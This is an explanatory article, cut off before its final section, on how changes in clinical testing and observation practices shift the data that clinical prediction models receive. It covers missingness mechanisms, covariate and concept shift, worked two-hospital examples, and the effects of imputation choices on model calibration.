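# Dataset Shift from Changes in How and When Patients Are Observed: Effects on Clinical Prediction Models

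## How patient records are made and what dataset shift means

A clinical prediction model uses patient information available when the estimate is needed to estimate the risk that a patient has a condition now or will have some outcome later. Hospitals use such models to flag patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, or who may die or return soon after discharge. Developers usually fit the models to electronic health records, which hospitals and clinics keep as they treat patients. Dataset shift is any difference between the data on which developers fitted a model and the data on which clinicians later use it. Shift can occur because populations age, new diseases arrive, or treatments improve. A less obvious cause is a change in testing habits, which can make a model's predictions wrong even if the patients and their illnesses stay the same, because the model's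 inputs depend on those habits.

### From an order to a row

A white blood cell count is a common blood test, and a high result often points to infection. In a patient's record, the result takes up one row, with a patient identifier, a code for the test, a number, perhaps a flag for an abnormal value, and one or more times (when someone ordered the test, drew the blood or reported the result). The row exists only if someone orders the test, even though every patient has white blood cells that could be counted.

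When a patient with a fever comes to an emergency department, what happens next depends on how ill the patient looks and on how the department divides work among its staff. *Reducing Unwarranted Variation in Emergency Department Laboratory Test Ordering*, a qualitative study from 2026, describes a department where registered nurses ordered most laboratory tests at triage, under a locally written guideline. Physicians ordered tests later in the visit, sometimes after reading the first results, and could either add a test to blood already in the laboratory or request a new sample. Two rows with the same test code in that department's records can therefore have different origins, because a nurse may have ordered one test under a rule that covers many patients, while a physician may have ordered the other out of concern for a particular patient.

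Factors other than the patient's health, such as staffing and equipment, affect the time recorded for a test result and sometimes whether there is a result at all. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, list how long a clinician takes to enter an order, which tests a laboratory offers in the evening or at weekends, and how automated the laboratory is. Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, add the physician's years of experience and tolerance of uncertainty, and the hospital's resources.

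The effect of payment is harder to trace to a single blood test. Agniel and colleagues list the policies of insurers and other payers among the influences on patient records. In their clearest example, financial rewards for depression screening led clinical practices to record far more new diagnoses. Rewarding a screening blood test, or no longer covering a repeat test, could plausibly change the number of recorded results in the same way.

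How often patients are tested also depends heavily on the setting. CLN Stat's *Which Patient Encounters Use Lab Tests?*, a news item about 72,197 encounters in one Virginia health system, reports laboratory testing in 98% of inpatient, 56% of emergency department and 29% of outpatient encounters. *Predicting Laboratory Test Ordering in Emergency Departments* (2026) cites a figure of nearly 80% for emergency department patients, with an average of 7.7 tests each. The samples differ, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that some emergency departments order tests more readily than others, but a developer who assumed that either figure was typical of emergency care could be wrong.

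The *observation process* is the set of decisions and routines that determine which measurements a patient gets and when. Investigators fix most of this process in advance in a research study with scheduled follow-up, but nobody does so in routine care, so it varies between patients, hospitals and years.

### Absent values

Most patients' records have no results for most tests, so anyone who fits a model to health records has to decide how to interpret the missing results. Statisticians sort the possible reasons for missing data into three *missingness mechanisms*, a classification that Singh and colleagues trace to Donald Rubin.

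- *Missing completely at random*: the absence has nothing to do with the patient. A porter drops a tube of blood, and the white cell count never reaches the record.
- *Missing at random*: the absence depends only on things that the record does contain. A clinic tests everyone over 65 and every third younger patient. Age explains the gaps, and among people of the same age the untested have, on average, the same white cell counts as the tested.
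- *Missing not at random*: the absence still depends on the unseen value, even after allowing for everything in the record. A physician orders the count because the patient looks grey and clammy, and nobody writes that down. Of two patients with identical records up to that point, the tested one is probably the sicker.

The term "missing at random" misleads many newcomers, since a value in this class can be missing for a systematic reason. Singh and colleagues report that gaps in health records are generally understood to be "missing not at random".

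Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, review the methods that prediction researchers have developed for this situation and distinguish two properties of the observation process. *Informative presence* means that the presence or absence of a patient's data at a given time carries information about the patient's health. In their example, one person has a single blood pressure reading, taken when the pressure was at its highest, while another has none because the pressure stayed normal and neither patient nor clinician saw a need to check. *Informative observation* means that the timing, frequency or intensity of measurement carries information about how the patient's health is changing. For example, one intensive-care patient may have many more glucose measurements than another, probably because that patient's glucose was higher and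 more erratic. Formally, whether a visit happens at a given moment depends on the outcome at that moment, even given everything in the record up to then.

Informative presence implies data missing not at random, but Sisk and colleagues distinguish the two. Ordinary missingness suggests that somebody meant to collect a value and did not get it, whereas in routine care often nobody intended to collect it. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, go further and treat the recorded result of a test that nobody ran as undefined rather than missing.

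All this is a nuisance to remove when estimating the effect of a drug, but it can also help with prediction. In 24 of the 36 articles reviewed by Sisk and colleagues, researchers used it in the most direct way, by giving the model inputs that describe the measuring. These inputs are called *observation features*. Examples are a count of tests, the hours since the last one, and a *missingness indicator*, which marks whether a given measurement is absent. Inputs built from the measured values, such as the latest white cell count or the trend in blood pressure, are called *physiological features*.

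### What an order predicts apart from its result

Agniel and colleagues' 2018 study examined how much information is carried by the fact that a test was done and the hour it was done. Earlier work had found, for instance, that patients with kidney failure were more likely than healthier patients to have creatinine, a marker of kidney function, measured between 10 pm and 6 am. But those studies covered few tests or few patients, and the 2018 study became the standard reference because of its scale. It included 669,452 patients with at least one clinical encounter at Brigham and Women's Hospital or Massachusetts General Hospital, both in Boston, in the year from 28 July 2005. The investigators examined 272 types of laboratory test and randomly picked one result of each type for each patient who had any. The outcome was whether the record showed the patient as alive three years after that year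 ended.

The first analysis ignored the test results and considered only whether each test was in the patient's record. In models that adjusted for age, sex and race, the presence of a test had a statistically significant association with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%), after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Having the test was associated with higher odds of death for 211 of these tests and lower odds for the other 22, which included tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen. A test order is therefore not always a sign of illness, because doctors order some tests for people who are well enough to attend a check-up.

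The timing of a white cell count adds information about survival beyond the result. Patients with a normal count from a 4 am test had a three-year survival of 85.4%. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm, even when the count was abnormal (93.0% if low, 91.4% if high). The difference was larger when patients were compared by the time since their previous test. Survival was 78.9% for patients with a normal count less than a day after the previous one, but 97.4% for those with a low count and 95.3% for those with a high count at least a year after. Timing predicts survival because doctors seldom order the test at 4 am, or twice in a day, unless they think the patient is sick, so the recorded time of an order reflects some of their judgment.

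For each test, the investigators then compared a model that used the result and any abnormal flag with a model that used the hour, the weekday and, where the patient had an earlier test of the same type, the interval between the two. Both models also included age, sex and race. The investigators could fit models with two consecutive results for 210 tests. In 174 of these, at least one kind of information improved on demographics alone, and timing outperformed the result in 118 of the 174 (68%). The interval between tests was the best single variable for 76 of the 210 tests, the result for 56 and the hour of day for 47.

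These numbers do not show that timing would predict better than a full account of a patient's physiology, because the models were deliberately simple, using one type of test at a time and no diagnoses, drugs or smoking history. The hour of a test also partly reflects where the patient is, since early-morning tests come from inpatients much more often than afternoon tests do, although Agniel and colleagues found that clinical setting explained only some of the association between hour and survival. The hour can also reflect biology, because some of the measured values follow a daily rhythm in the body. For 56 tests, including lactate, troponin (a marker of heart damage) and several blood gases, the result predicted better than the timing. Still, for 127 of the 210 tests, result and timing together predicted better than either alone.

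### How to score a prediction

Three measures recur in comparisons of fuller models. The first is *discrimination*, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual statistic is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. The C-index measures the same thing when the outcome is a time, such as time to death.

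*Calibration* is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them should have the outcome. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every predicted risk doesn't change the AUROC, because the patients stay in the same order. But a doctor who treats everyone above a 10% threshold would then miss the patients whose original predicted risk was between 10% and 20%.

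*Log loss* is sensitive to both faults. For a predicted risk p, a patient who has the outcome contributes −ln(p) and a patient who does not contributes −ln(1 − p). The score is the average over all patients, so lower is better. For someone who stays well, a prediction of 60% contributes 0.92 and a prediction of 90% contributes 2.30, because the penalty rises steeply as a wrong prediction becomes more extreme.

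### The public intensive-care databases

Much of the research on changing observation uses a few hospital databases that are open to outside researchers. MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) both come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital separate from the two that Agniel and colleagues studied. MIMIC-III covers intensive-care stays from 2001 to 2012. MIMIC-IV adds the emergency department. Ramadan and Liu (2025), who used it to predict deaths in hospital, give its span as 2008 to 2019, and later releases run to 2022. Because the two versions share a hospital and some years, testing a model built on one with data from the other is not really an external test. To protect privacy, the curators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount. This preserves the interval between two tests on the same patient but hides the true calendar year,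 which MIMIC-IV gives only as a three-year band. The eICU Collaborative Research Database holds intensive-care stays from 208 hospitals across the United States in 2014 and 2015, and researchers usually use it to check whether a finding from Boston holds elsewhere.

A 2026 study used MIMIC-IV for a more demanding version of the 2018 comparison, with many tests in each model instead of one. It used 305,732 admissions, 61% of them emergency or urgent, and trained one set of models on laboratory and vital-sign values and another on ordering patterns without any results. On admissions held back for testing, the models trained on values predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.932, and those trained on ordering patterns with 0.905. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.924 and 0.912 for sepsis, 0.882 and 0.835 for acute kidney injury, and 0.705 and 0.702 for readmission within 30 days.

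When the models use a full panel of results, the values again predict better than the ordering patterns, an advantage they had mostly lost in the models that used one test at a time. But the margin is small for three of the four outcomes, and models with both kinds of input barely improved on values alone (0.934 for death, 0.926 for sepsis). Ordering patterns and results seem to carry much the same information about who is in danger. This is a problem for developers, because a model given both can rely on either, and its accuracy at the hospital where it was built gives little indication of which one it uses. The ordering patterns also predicted death about equally well by day and by night, with an AUROC of 0.901 among daytime admissions and 0.916 among nighttime admissions. But all these patients were in a single hospital, so the training data and the test data reflected the same ordering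 habits.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

When habits of observing patients differ, the effect depends on which part of the data changes. If X is a model's inputs and Y is the outcome, their joint distribution is the product of P(X), how common each combination of inputs is, and P(Y | X), the risk of the outcome for patients with those inputs. A prediction model estimates P(Y | X).

In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, a family practice uses a model that predicts heart attacks from age, blood pressure and smoking, and a retirement village opens nearby. The practice now sees many more people in their seventies, but a 75-year-old non-smoker with a given blood pressure has the same risk as before. If the model's estimate of that risk was accurate, it remains accurate, but the model's AUROC may fall because patients of similar age are harder to rank by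 risk. If the developers had data on few 75-year-olds, the model's estimates for them may have been poor from the start.

In *concept shift*, P(Y | X) changes. For example, a hospital might use age and oxygen level to predict deaths from pneumonia, and then adopt a better treatment. Patients arrive with the same ages and oxygen levels as before, but fewer of them die. The model now overstates their risk, and the hospital can't detect this from the inputs alone. If the treatment lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, the ranking of patients by risk hardly changes, so a hospital that monitors only the AUROC could miss the problem for years.

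In both examples, measurement practices stayed the same. Sisk and colleagues warn that models with observation features may not carry over to a setting with different measurement protocols. Agniel and colleagues say a model built on their timing variables might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, and would need updating as practice changed. A 4 am white cell count was a bad sign in Boston in 2005 because few people had one. If a hospital moved its routine morning blood round to 4 am, such tests would become common (covariate shift) and would no longer indicate that a patient was sicker (concept shift). An *observation shift*, a change in the observation process while patients and disease stay the same, can therefore cause both kinds of shift at once.

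## How one change in testing alters both the inputs and the risk they imply

An observation shift changes the data a model receives but not the patients, so a precise definition must separate a patient's true state from the patient's record. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) give such a definition in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. They call the observation process "clinical presence" and a change in it a "clinical presence shift".

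### The definition, step by step

The definition needs five quantities.

- X is the patient's true value on every input that clinicians could measure, whether or not anyone measures it.
- O is a list with one entry per test: 1 if staff did the test, 0 if they did not.
- E is the time since the patient's last encounter.
- X* is what reaches the record.
- Y is the outcome.

Let q stand for a probability distribution. In an observation shift, staff see patients at different intervals or do different tests, so q(E, O) changes. The mix of patients, q(X), stays fixed, and so does q(Y | X, E, O), the risk for a patient with given true values, timing and tests. Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the recorded inputs, q(X*), and the risk those inputs imply, q(Y | X*), then both change, which makes the shift both a covariate shift and a concept shift.

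For each test, X* holds the true value if the entry in O is 1 and a blank if it is 0. The frequency of a given record therefore depends on how many patients could have produced it, q(X), and on how often staff give such patients that set of tests at that time, q(E, O | X). If staff change their testing habits, the mix of records generally changes (covariate shift), even though the mix of patients stays the same.

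The concept shift takes one more step. Take all the patients who share a record, with tests o, interval e and recorded values x_rec. They also have true values that nobody measured, x_blank, and these differ from patient to patient. The risk that goes with the record is an average over them:

q(Y | x_rec, e, o) = Σ q(Y | x_rec, x_blank, e, o) × q(x_blank | x_rec, e, o)

The sum runs over every possible x_blank. The definition holds the first factor fixed. The other factor describes which patients lie behind the blanks, and Bayes' rule splits it in two:

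q(x_blank | x_rec, e, o) ∝ q(x_blank | x_rec) × q(e, o | x_rec, x_blank)

The term q(x_blank | x_rec) comes from the mix of patients, so it is also fixed, but q(e, o | x_rec, x_blank) is the testing rule itself. A new rule can change which patients have the same blanks, and so change their average risk even though no individual's risk has changed. The interval e enters the formula just as the tests do, so a two-hour gap between measurements can imply one risk where nurses measure sooner when they are worried about a patient and another where they measure everyone every two hours.

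Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Robust prediction under missingness shifts*, express the best possible prediction from incomplete data as the same kind of average. They note that each pattern of missing inputs has its own best prediction, so d inputs can require up to 2^d different predictions. For the 21 laboratory tests that Jeanselme and colleagues used, that is more than two million, and a change in testing habits could in principle alter nearly all of them.

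### Two hospitals with the same patients

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients. At each hospital, 200 patients are severely ill and have a 40% risk of the outcome, and the other 800 have a 5% risk. The expected number of outcomes at each hospital is therefore 80 + 40 = 120, or 12% of patients. A single test identifies severity perfectly, and testing does not affect the outcome.

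Doctors at Hospital A order the test when a patient looks ill. They test 90% of the severe patients (180) and 10% of the others (80), leaving 740 patients (74%) untested. Only 20 of the untested patients are severe, so we expect 20 × 0.40 + 720 × 0.05 = 44 outcomes in this group, a risk of 5.9%.

Hospital B tests a random half of its patients. Of the 500 it leaves untested, 100 are severe, so the expected number of outcomes in this group is 100 × 0.40 + 400 × 0.05 = 60, a risk of 12%.

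Suppose a developer with plenty of data from Hospital A fits a model whose only input is the test result, or a marker that the result is missing. The model will reproduce the risks at Hospital A. Suppose Hospital B then adopts this model.

| What the record holds | Share of patients at A | Share of patients at B | True risk at A | True risk at B | Prediction of A's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
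| Result: severe | 18% | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Result: not severe | 8% | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| No test | 74% | 50% | 5.9% | 12% | 5.9% |
| All patients | 100% | 100% | 12% | 12% | 12% at A, 9.0% at B |

The shares differ in every row, which is the covariate shift. The true risk differs only for patients with no test, and all of the model's error at B comes from them. The model predicts about half their true risk, which lowers its average prediction at B to 0.10 × 40% + 0.40 × 5% + 0.50 × 5.9% = 9.0%, compared with a true average risk of 12%.

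At A, the absence of a test lowers the chance that a patient is severely ill from 20% to 2.7% (20 of 740), because a doctor has looked at the patient and seen no need to test. At B, testing is random, so the chance stays at 20%. A's model, when used at B, still treats untested patients as if a doctor had seen no need to test them. If clinicians at B gave extra monitoring to everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, they would give none of it to the 500 untested patients, who account for half of the hospital's 120 outcomes.

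### When only the inputs change

Suppose instead that Hospital A had tested the same number of patients, 260, but picked them at random. It would have tested 52 of the severe patients and 208 of the others. The 740 untested patients would include 148 severe ones, and the expected number of outcomes among the 740 would be 88.8, a risk of 12%. The model would then predict 40%, 5% and 12% for the three kinds of record, and all three predictions would be right at Hospital B. The mix of records would still differ, with 74% of patients untested at Hospital A and 50% at Hospital B, but this would only be covariate shift.

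Hospital A tests 26% of its patients in both versions of the example, and only the choice of patients differs. Jeanselme and colleagues word the definition loosely, as a change in q(E, O), the overall distribution of timing and tests. If A switched from testing the patients who look ill to testing a random 26%, q(O) would not change, yet an untested patient's risk would double. The derivation requires a change in q(E, O | X), the rule that connects testing to the patient's true state. Rockenschaub and colleagues define their *missingness shift* in this conditional form, which is safer to use.

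They also prove a general condition under which the implied risk stays the same. If the missingness mechanism is *ignorable* in both places, meaning that values are missing at random or completely at random, the best prediction for each pattern of gaps is the same in both. This is because a testing rule that does not vary with x_blank cancels out of the formula above. Random testing at B meets the condition, but testing by appearance at A does not, so the guarantee is lost. A hospital therefore can't protect itself by making its own testing ignorable if its model comes from a hospital where testing is not.

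Without the guarantee, the risk may or may not change. In the example, the risk of untested patients depends on the ratio between the share of severe patients left untested and the share of other patients left untested. At A, these shares are 10% and 90%, a ratio of one to nine. A third hospital that tested 95% of its severe patients and 55% of the others would leave 5% and 45% untested, which is the same ratio. Its untested patients would also have a risk of 5.9%, so A's model would happen to be well calibrated there.

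Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, prove a similar result: a change in missingness is a covariate shift only if the record marks which values are missing and they go missing either at random or for reasons that lie in fully recorded inputs. Suppose that the hospitals' files hold only a flag for known severe illness, so that an untested patient looks the same as one with a reassuring result. If A tests a random 26% of patients, its unflagged patients have a risk of 10.5%. If B tests a random half, its unflagged patients have a risk of 8.9%. This is concept shift even though both hospitals test at random, because patients with the same recorded inputs have a different risk at each hospital.

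### Why the usual checks miss it

Developers often check a model on a random part of their data that they set aside before fitting it. At Hospital A, about 74% of the patients in a random fifth would be untested, and those untested patients would have a risk of about 5.9%, just as in the remaining four-fifths. The model would pass this check, and would pass more convincingly with more data, because the sampling error would shrink while both parts still reflected A's testing rule. A random split can reveal *overfitting*, where a model fits chance features of its development data, but it can't show how the model would perform under different testing habits, because the habits of A's doctors are a real and stable pattern in both parts.

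Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, write that people often mistake random splitting for a methodological strength. They object especially to calling the two parts independent, since both come from the same source. They add that splitting wastes data and lets developers repeat the split until the result looks good. For checks on the development data, they prefer resampling methods such as bootstrapping, in which the developer repeats the modelling on many samples drawn from the full dataset. These methods estimate overfitting better, but in the example every sample would still come from Hospital A. Exposing the problem requires data from patients whom staff observed under another rule, as when Jeanselme and colleagues tested models fitted to weekday admissions on patients admitted at weekends.

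Even an evaluation at Hospital B could miss this error if it looked only at the AUROC. A's model has an AUROC of 0.741 at A and 0.699 at B, but the drop doesn't come from moving the model, since a model fitted at B would also score 0.699. The two models score the same because the true risks at B (40%, 12% and 5%) put the three kinds of record in the same order as A's predictions (40%, 5.9% and 5%), and the AUROC depends only on the order. The AUROC is lower at B because random testing finds fewer of the severe patients, which gives any model less information. If B had tested a random 70% of its patients, A's model would have had the same AUROC as at A, 0.741, even though its predictions for untested patients would still have been about half the true risk.

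Discrimination is preserved here because the example is so simple. If the test could also give an intermediate result with a risk of 8%, A's model would rank B's untested patients (predicted 5.9%, true risk 12%) below patients with that result, whose risk is lower. Such reversals seem likely in a model with dozens of inputs, though how much they lower the AUROC would depend on how many patients they affect.

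Collins and colleagues say that poor performance in validation is more likely to reflect a substantial loss of calibration than of discrimination. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* gives an example, though the cause wasn't a change in clinical testing. A score built on a 2015 survey and left unchanged kept an AUROC between 0.852 and 0.860 in the surveys from 2017 to 2023, but the number of attempts was 82.5% of what the score predicted in 2017 and about 102% in 2021.

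Average calibration can also mislead. Suppose Hospital B multiplies every prediction by 1.34 to raise the average from 9.0% to the correct 12%. Untested patients then get a prediction of 8.0%, which is still too low, and patients with a severe result get 53% instead of the original, correct 40%. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* found a similar failure with conformal prediction in GOSSIS, a multi-hospital intensive-care dataset. Conformal prediction gives each patient a set of possible outcomes that should include the true one with a chosen frequency, here 90%. The standard method reached 90% over all patients but only 82% among those with few missing values. To detect an observation shift, evaluators should therefore check calibration separately for patients with different patterns of testing.

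### Where observation shift belongs among other shifts

Covariate shift and concept shift are defined by which distribution changed, not by why it changed. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, sort shifts by their source instead. *Population-level shifts* are changes in the patients, such as their ages, how common a disease is among them, or who is referred. *Exposure, selection and observation-level shifts*, a broad middle category, arise from how institutions treat patients, admit them to the data and record them. *Definition-level shifts* change what an entry means, as when the official criteria for sepsis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction. Butler and colleagues offer these categories as a heuristic and say that they overlap and are not exhaustive.

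The source of the shift determines which remedy can work. Butler and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Because the distributions of the inputs differ, the investigators try *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new hospital's patients. This hardly helps, because the two hospitals use different monitors, which produce different readings for the same patient. The right remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

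Importance weighting also fails in the two-hospital example. Reweighting A's records can match B's mix of 10% with a severe result, 40% with a reassuring one and 50% with none. But it does not correct the risk implied by a missing result, because the outcomes in the untested group still come from patients whom A's doctors chose not to test. The estimated risk for that group therefore stays at 5.9%, and the overall average stays at 9.0%.

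Observation shift also closely resembles shifts in treatment. Butler and colleagues consider a model that predicts severe dementia within two years, partly from whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. At a clinic that prescribes the drug only when symptoms are advanced, a prescription suggests that severe dementia is near. A model trained there would overstate the risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug at the earliest signs. A prescription, like a test order, records a clinician's decision, so the risk it implies depends on the clinician's threshold.

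In theory, population-level shifts do less harm to a model's performance. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) covers shifts in which the mix of patients changes but the causal mechanism does not. A prognostic model usually predicts an outcome from its causes, so the change is a covariate shift, like the one the retirement village caused. Calibration holds, but the AUROC may rise or fall. A diagnostic model usually predicts a disease from the symptoms it causes. If the disease becomes more common, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not, so discrimination holds and calibration fails. van Amsterdam tested this on 1,170 published validations of cardiovascular models and found, as the theory predicts, that discrimination varied more among the prognostic models. Only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, so the comparison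 is unbalanced.

An observation shift can change both P(Y | X*) and P(X* | Y). In the two-hospital example, the table shows the change in P(Y | X*), and the testing rates show the change in P(X* | Y). Among patients who go on to have the outcome, 37% are untested at A and 50% at B. Among those who do not, 79% are untested at A and 50% at B. When both distributions change, there is no general reason to expect either calibration or discrimination to hold.

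### How much the definition assumes

The 2025 definition assumes that recorded values are the true values. Butler and colleagues' monitors break this assumption, and so does a clinic that records the weight patients report instead of weighing them. In such cases, X* changes even if staff test the same patients at the same times. These are observation-level shifts in the 2026 framework, but the 2025 definition does not cover them.

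Assuming a fixed q(X) is much stronger, because a hospital seldom changes how it tests patients and nothing else. The assumption is most plausible when only record-keeping changes. Zhou and colleagues worked with a regional healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many of the rest had probably been vaccinated at a pharmacy or stadium without the provider's knowledge. A new question on the intake form would immediately raise the recorded rate without changing anyone's health. By contrast, wider criteria for lung cancer screening, which Butler and colleagues discuss, would lead doctors to diagnose some patients earlier, before they had lost much weight, so the patients who enter the data with a diagnosis would be different. Butler and colleagues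 think that several components usually shift at once in healthcare. Shahin and colleagues derive limits on how far records alone can separate physiology from the process of care, so a hospital may be unable to tell from its own data whether its patients have stayed the same.

An earlier version of the idea, *DeepJoint* (Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues, 2022), held P(Y | X) fixed, which implies that a change in testing does not affect patients' outcomes. The other fixed term in the 2025 version, q(Y | X, E, O), also conditions on timing and tests, so a test can change the outcome, for instance by prompting treatment, as long as its effect is the same before and after the shift.

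The newer version can't easily accommodate a reason for testing that lies outside X. Suppose that the test in the two-hospital example measured something irrelevant, and that severity showed only in the patient's appearance, which nobody records. Doctors at A would still test 180 severe patients and 80 others, so the tested patients would have a risk of 29% (76 in 260) whatever their results, compared with 12% at B. The two hospitals have identical patients and the test harms nobody, yet q(Y | X, E, O) differs between them because being tested at A is a sign of severity that X doesn't include. To keep this term fixed, X has to include everything that influences both the decision to test and the outcome, and a list of laboratory values omits signs such as the grey, clammy look that can lead a doctor to order a test.

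## Missing tests, imputation and gaps the record does not show

A missing test result can itself be informative, so a developer has to choose whether a model should use that information. The choice affects how the model behaves when testing habits change. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, treat the two options as different quantities that a model can estimate.

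### Two risks for the same patient

In one example, an emergency department uses a model that predicts severe traumatic brain injury partly from whether the patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting. Staff find out by asking, and a patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer. Patients with a missing answer are therefore more likely to have a brain injury than patients who answered, whether they said yes or no.

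Let X_o be the recorded inputs, M the list of missing inputs, and Y the outcome. The *missingness-unconditional* (MU) risk, Pr(Y | X_o), is the risk given the recorded values alone. The *missingness-conditional* (MC) risk, Pr(Y | X_o, M), is the risk given both the recorded values and which inputs are missing. If the only input is the answer to one question and a patient gives no answer, the MU risk is the risk among all patients, while the MC risk is the risk among patients who give no answer.

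A hypothetical example shows how much MC and MU risk can differ. Of 1,000 patients, 200 take an anticoagulant, and 40 of these (20%) have a brain injury. Of the other 800, 60 (7.5%) have one. Half of the patients with a brain injury and 10% of those without one can't say whether they take the drug. These proportions are the same for patients who take it and those who don't. Of the 140 patients who can't answer, 50 have a brain injury, so their MC risk is 35.7%. Their MU risk is 10%, the rate among all 1,000 patients. Of the 164 patients who say they take the drug, 20 have a brain injury, so their MC risk is 12.2%. Their MU risk is 20%, the rate among all 200 patients who take it, including those who couldn't answer.

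The two risks are equal if, among patients with the same recorded values, that particular pattern of gaps is unrelated to the outcome. Catoire and colleagues call this condition *non-informative missingness for the outcome*. A weaker condition requires this only for complete records. It holds, for instance, when doctors order a test because of the quantity it measures and have no other information about the outcome. A recorded result then implies the same risk whoever ordered the test, although a missing result is still informative. This is why, in the earlier example of two hospitals with the same patients, Hospital A's model was wrong at Hospital B only for untested patients.

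Data can be missing at random without meeting either condition. In the anticoagulant example, whether a patient answers does not depend on drug use once we know who has a brain injury. A developer whose file holds every patient's final diagnosis can therefore treat the answers as missing at random. But the doctor using the model doesn't have the diagnosis yet, so a missing answer is informative to them.

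The MC risk is easier to estimate than the MU risk because a patient's file always shows the recorded values and which ones are missing. The developer can estimate it whatever the reason for the gaps. For a patient who reports drug use, the MU risk also depends on how many drug users without a recorded answer have a brain injury. The files don't identify those drug users, so estimating the MU risk requires an assumption about why answers are missing.

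The MC risk also uses more information, so it gives more accurate predictions as long as the missingness mechanism stays the same. But suppose the hospital connects to pharmacy records, which supply the drug history of a random 90% of patients, whether or not they can speak. The true risks become 20% for a yes, 7.5% for a no and 10% for a gap, which are the MU risks, so a model that learned the MC risks would now be wrong for every patient.

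Catoire and colleagues say that such a shift does not affect a consistent MU prediction. The quantity being estimated does stay the same, but how well it fits patients with a given record changes. Before the pharmacy link, a model of the MU risk would have given a 10% risk to the patients who could not answer, although more than a third of them had a brain injury.

### Four ways to handle a gap

The table shows what a developer with plenty of data would get from common methods in the anticoagulant example, and how the predictions compare with the true risks before and after the pharmacy link.

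| Anticoagulant use in the record | True risk before the link | Multiple imputation | Missingness indicator or submodels | Gaps filled with "no" | True risk after the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12.2% | 20% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 20% |
| No | 4.3% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 9.6% | 7.5% |
| Missing | 35.7% | 10% | 35.7% | 9.6% | 10% |

*Multiple imputation* draws several plausible values for each missing one from a model based on the other variables, including the outcome. The developer fits the prediction model to each completed dataset and pools the results. This method targets the MU risk, and it succeeds here because the answers are missing at random in the developer's file. If missingness still depends on the unseen value, the method can get both target risks wrong. If the developer at Hospital A had used it, the completed data would have held about 630 severely ill patients instead of 200,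 and a severe result would have implied a risk of 18% instead of 40%. Trying to make a model independent of its own hospital's testing can therefore make it inaccurate at that hospital.

Multiple imputation is also hard to use at the bedside, where the outcome is unknown and the original data are usually unavailable. A simpler method, *regression imputation*, fills each gap with a single best guess from the other inputs, using a formula that developers can publish with the model.

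Any imputation model learns from patients who have the value and is applied to patients who do not. Shannon, Liu and Reluga (2026), in *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation*, point out that this is a covariate shift if values are missing at random. Under that assumption, the relation between the variables is the same in both groups, so a model that captures it accurately also works for patients without the value. But a straight line fitted to a curved relation will fit best where tests were common, and may fit poorly where they were rare. Giving more weight to patients who resembled those missing the value reduced imputation error (root mean squared error) by 3% on average in their simulations. This modest gain depends on the values being missing at random.

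*Missingness indicators* let the model learn a separate effect for each gap, so it targets the MC risk, though the developer still has to fill each gap with some value. To reach that target in general, the model may need interaction terms, which let the effect of one input depend on whether another is missing. The learned effects describe whoever went unmeasured during development, so they mislead if testing changes. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) showed this with synthetic data. The model can mislead even if everyone is measured. If the pharmacy link supplied every patient's drug history, the indicator would never be used, but the model would still predict 12.2% for a yes and 4.3% for a no. Its average prediction would be 5.9%, although 10% of patients have a brain injury.

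*Pattern submodels* are separate models for each combination of recorded inputs, each fitted only to patients with that combination. Each submodel therefore targets the MC risk, whatever the missingness mechanism. A shift changes the correct prediction for each pattern, as it does with indicators. It can also make a rare pattern common, so that many patients get predictions from a submodel fitted to only a few patients.

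*Mean imputation* replaces a gap with the average of the recorded values. Which target it estimates depends on the prediction model that follows. In the example, the average recorded answer is 0.19, with no coded as 0 and yes as 1. No real patient has that value, so a flexible model, such as one built from decision trees, can treat it as a marker for a gap. Catoire and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Le Morvan and colleagues that almost any fixed rule for filling gaps reaches the MC risk in this way if the model is flexible enough. Mean imputation then has the same weakness as an indicator. A linear model can't single out one value and in general estimates neither target.

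For a yes-or-no input, mean imputation usually fills in the most common category, which here is "no". This removes the marker, so no model can distinguish patients who said no from those who could not answer. In the table, both groups get a predicted risk of 9.6%, which is more than double the first group's true risk and about a quarter of the second's. After the pharmacy link, the average prediction is still 10.0%, so a check of average calibration would not detect a problem. Yet the model would predict a risk of 12.2% for patients who take the drug, when their risk is 20%.

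### What happened in simulations and hospital data

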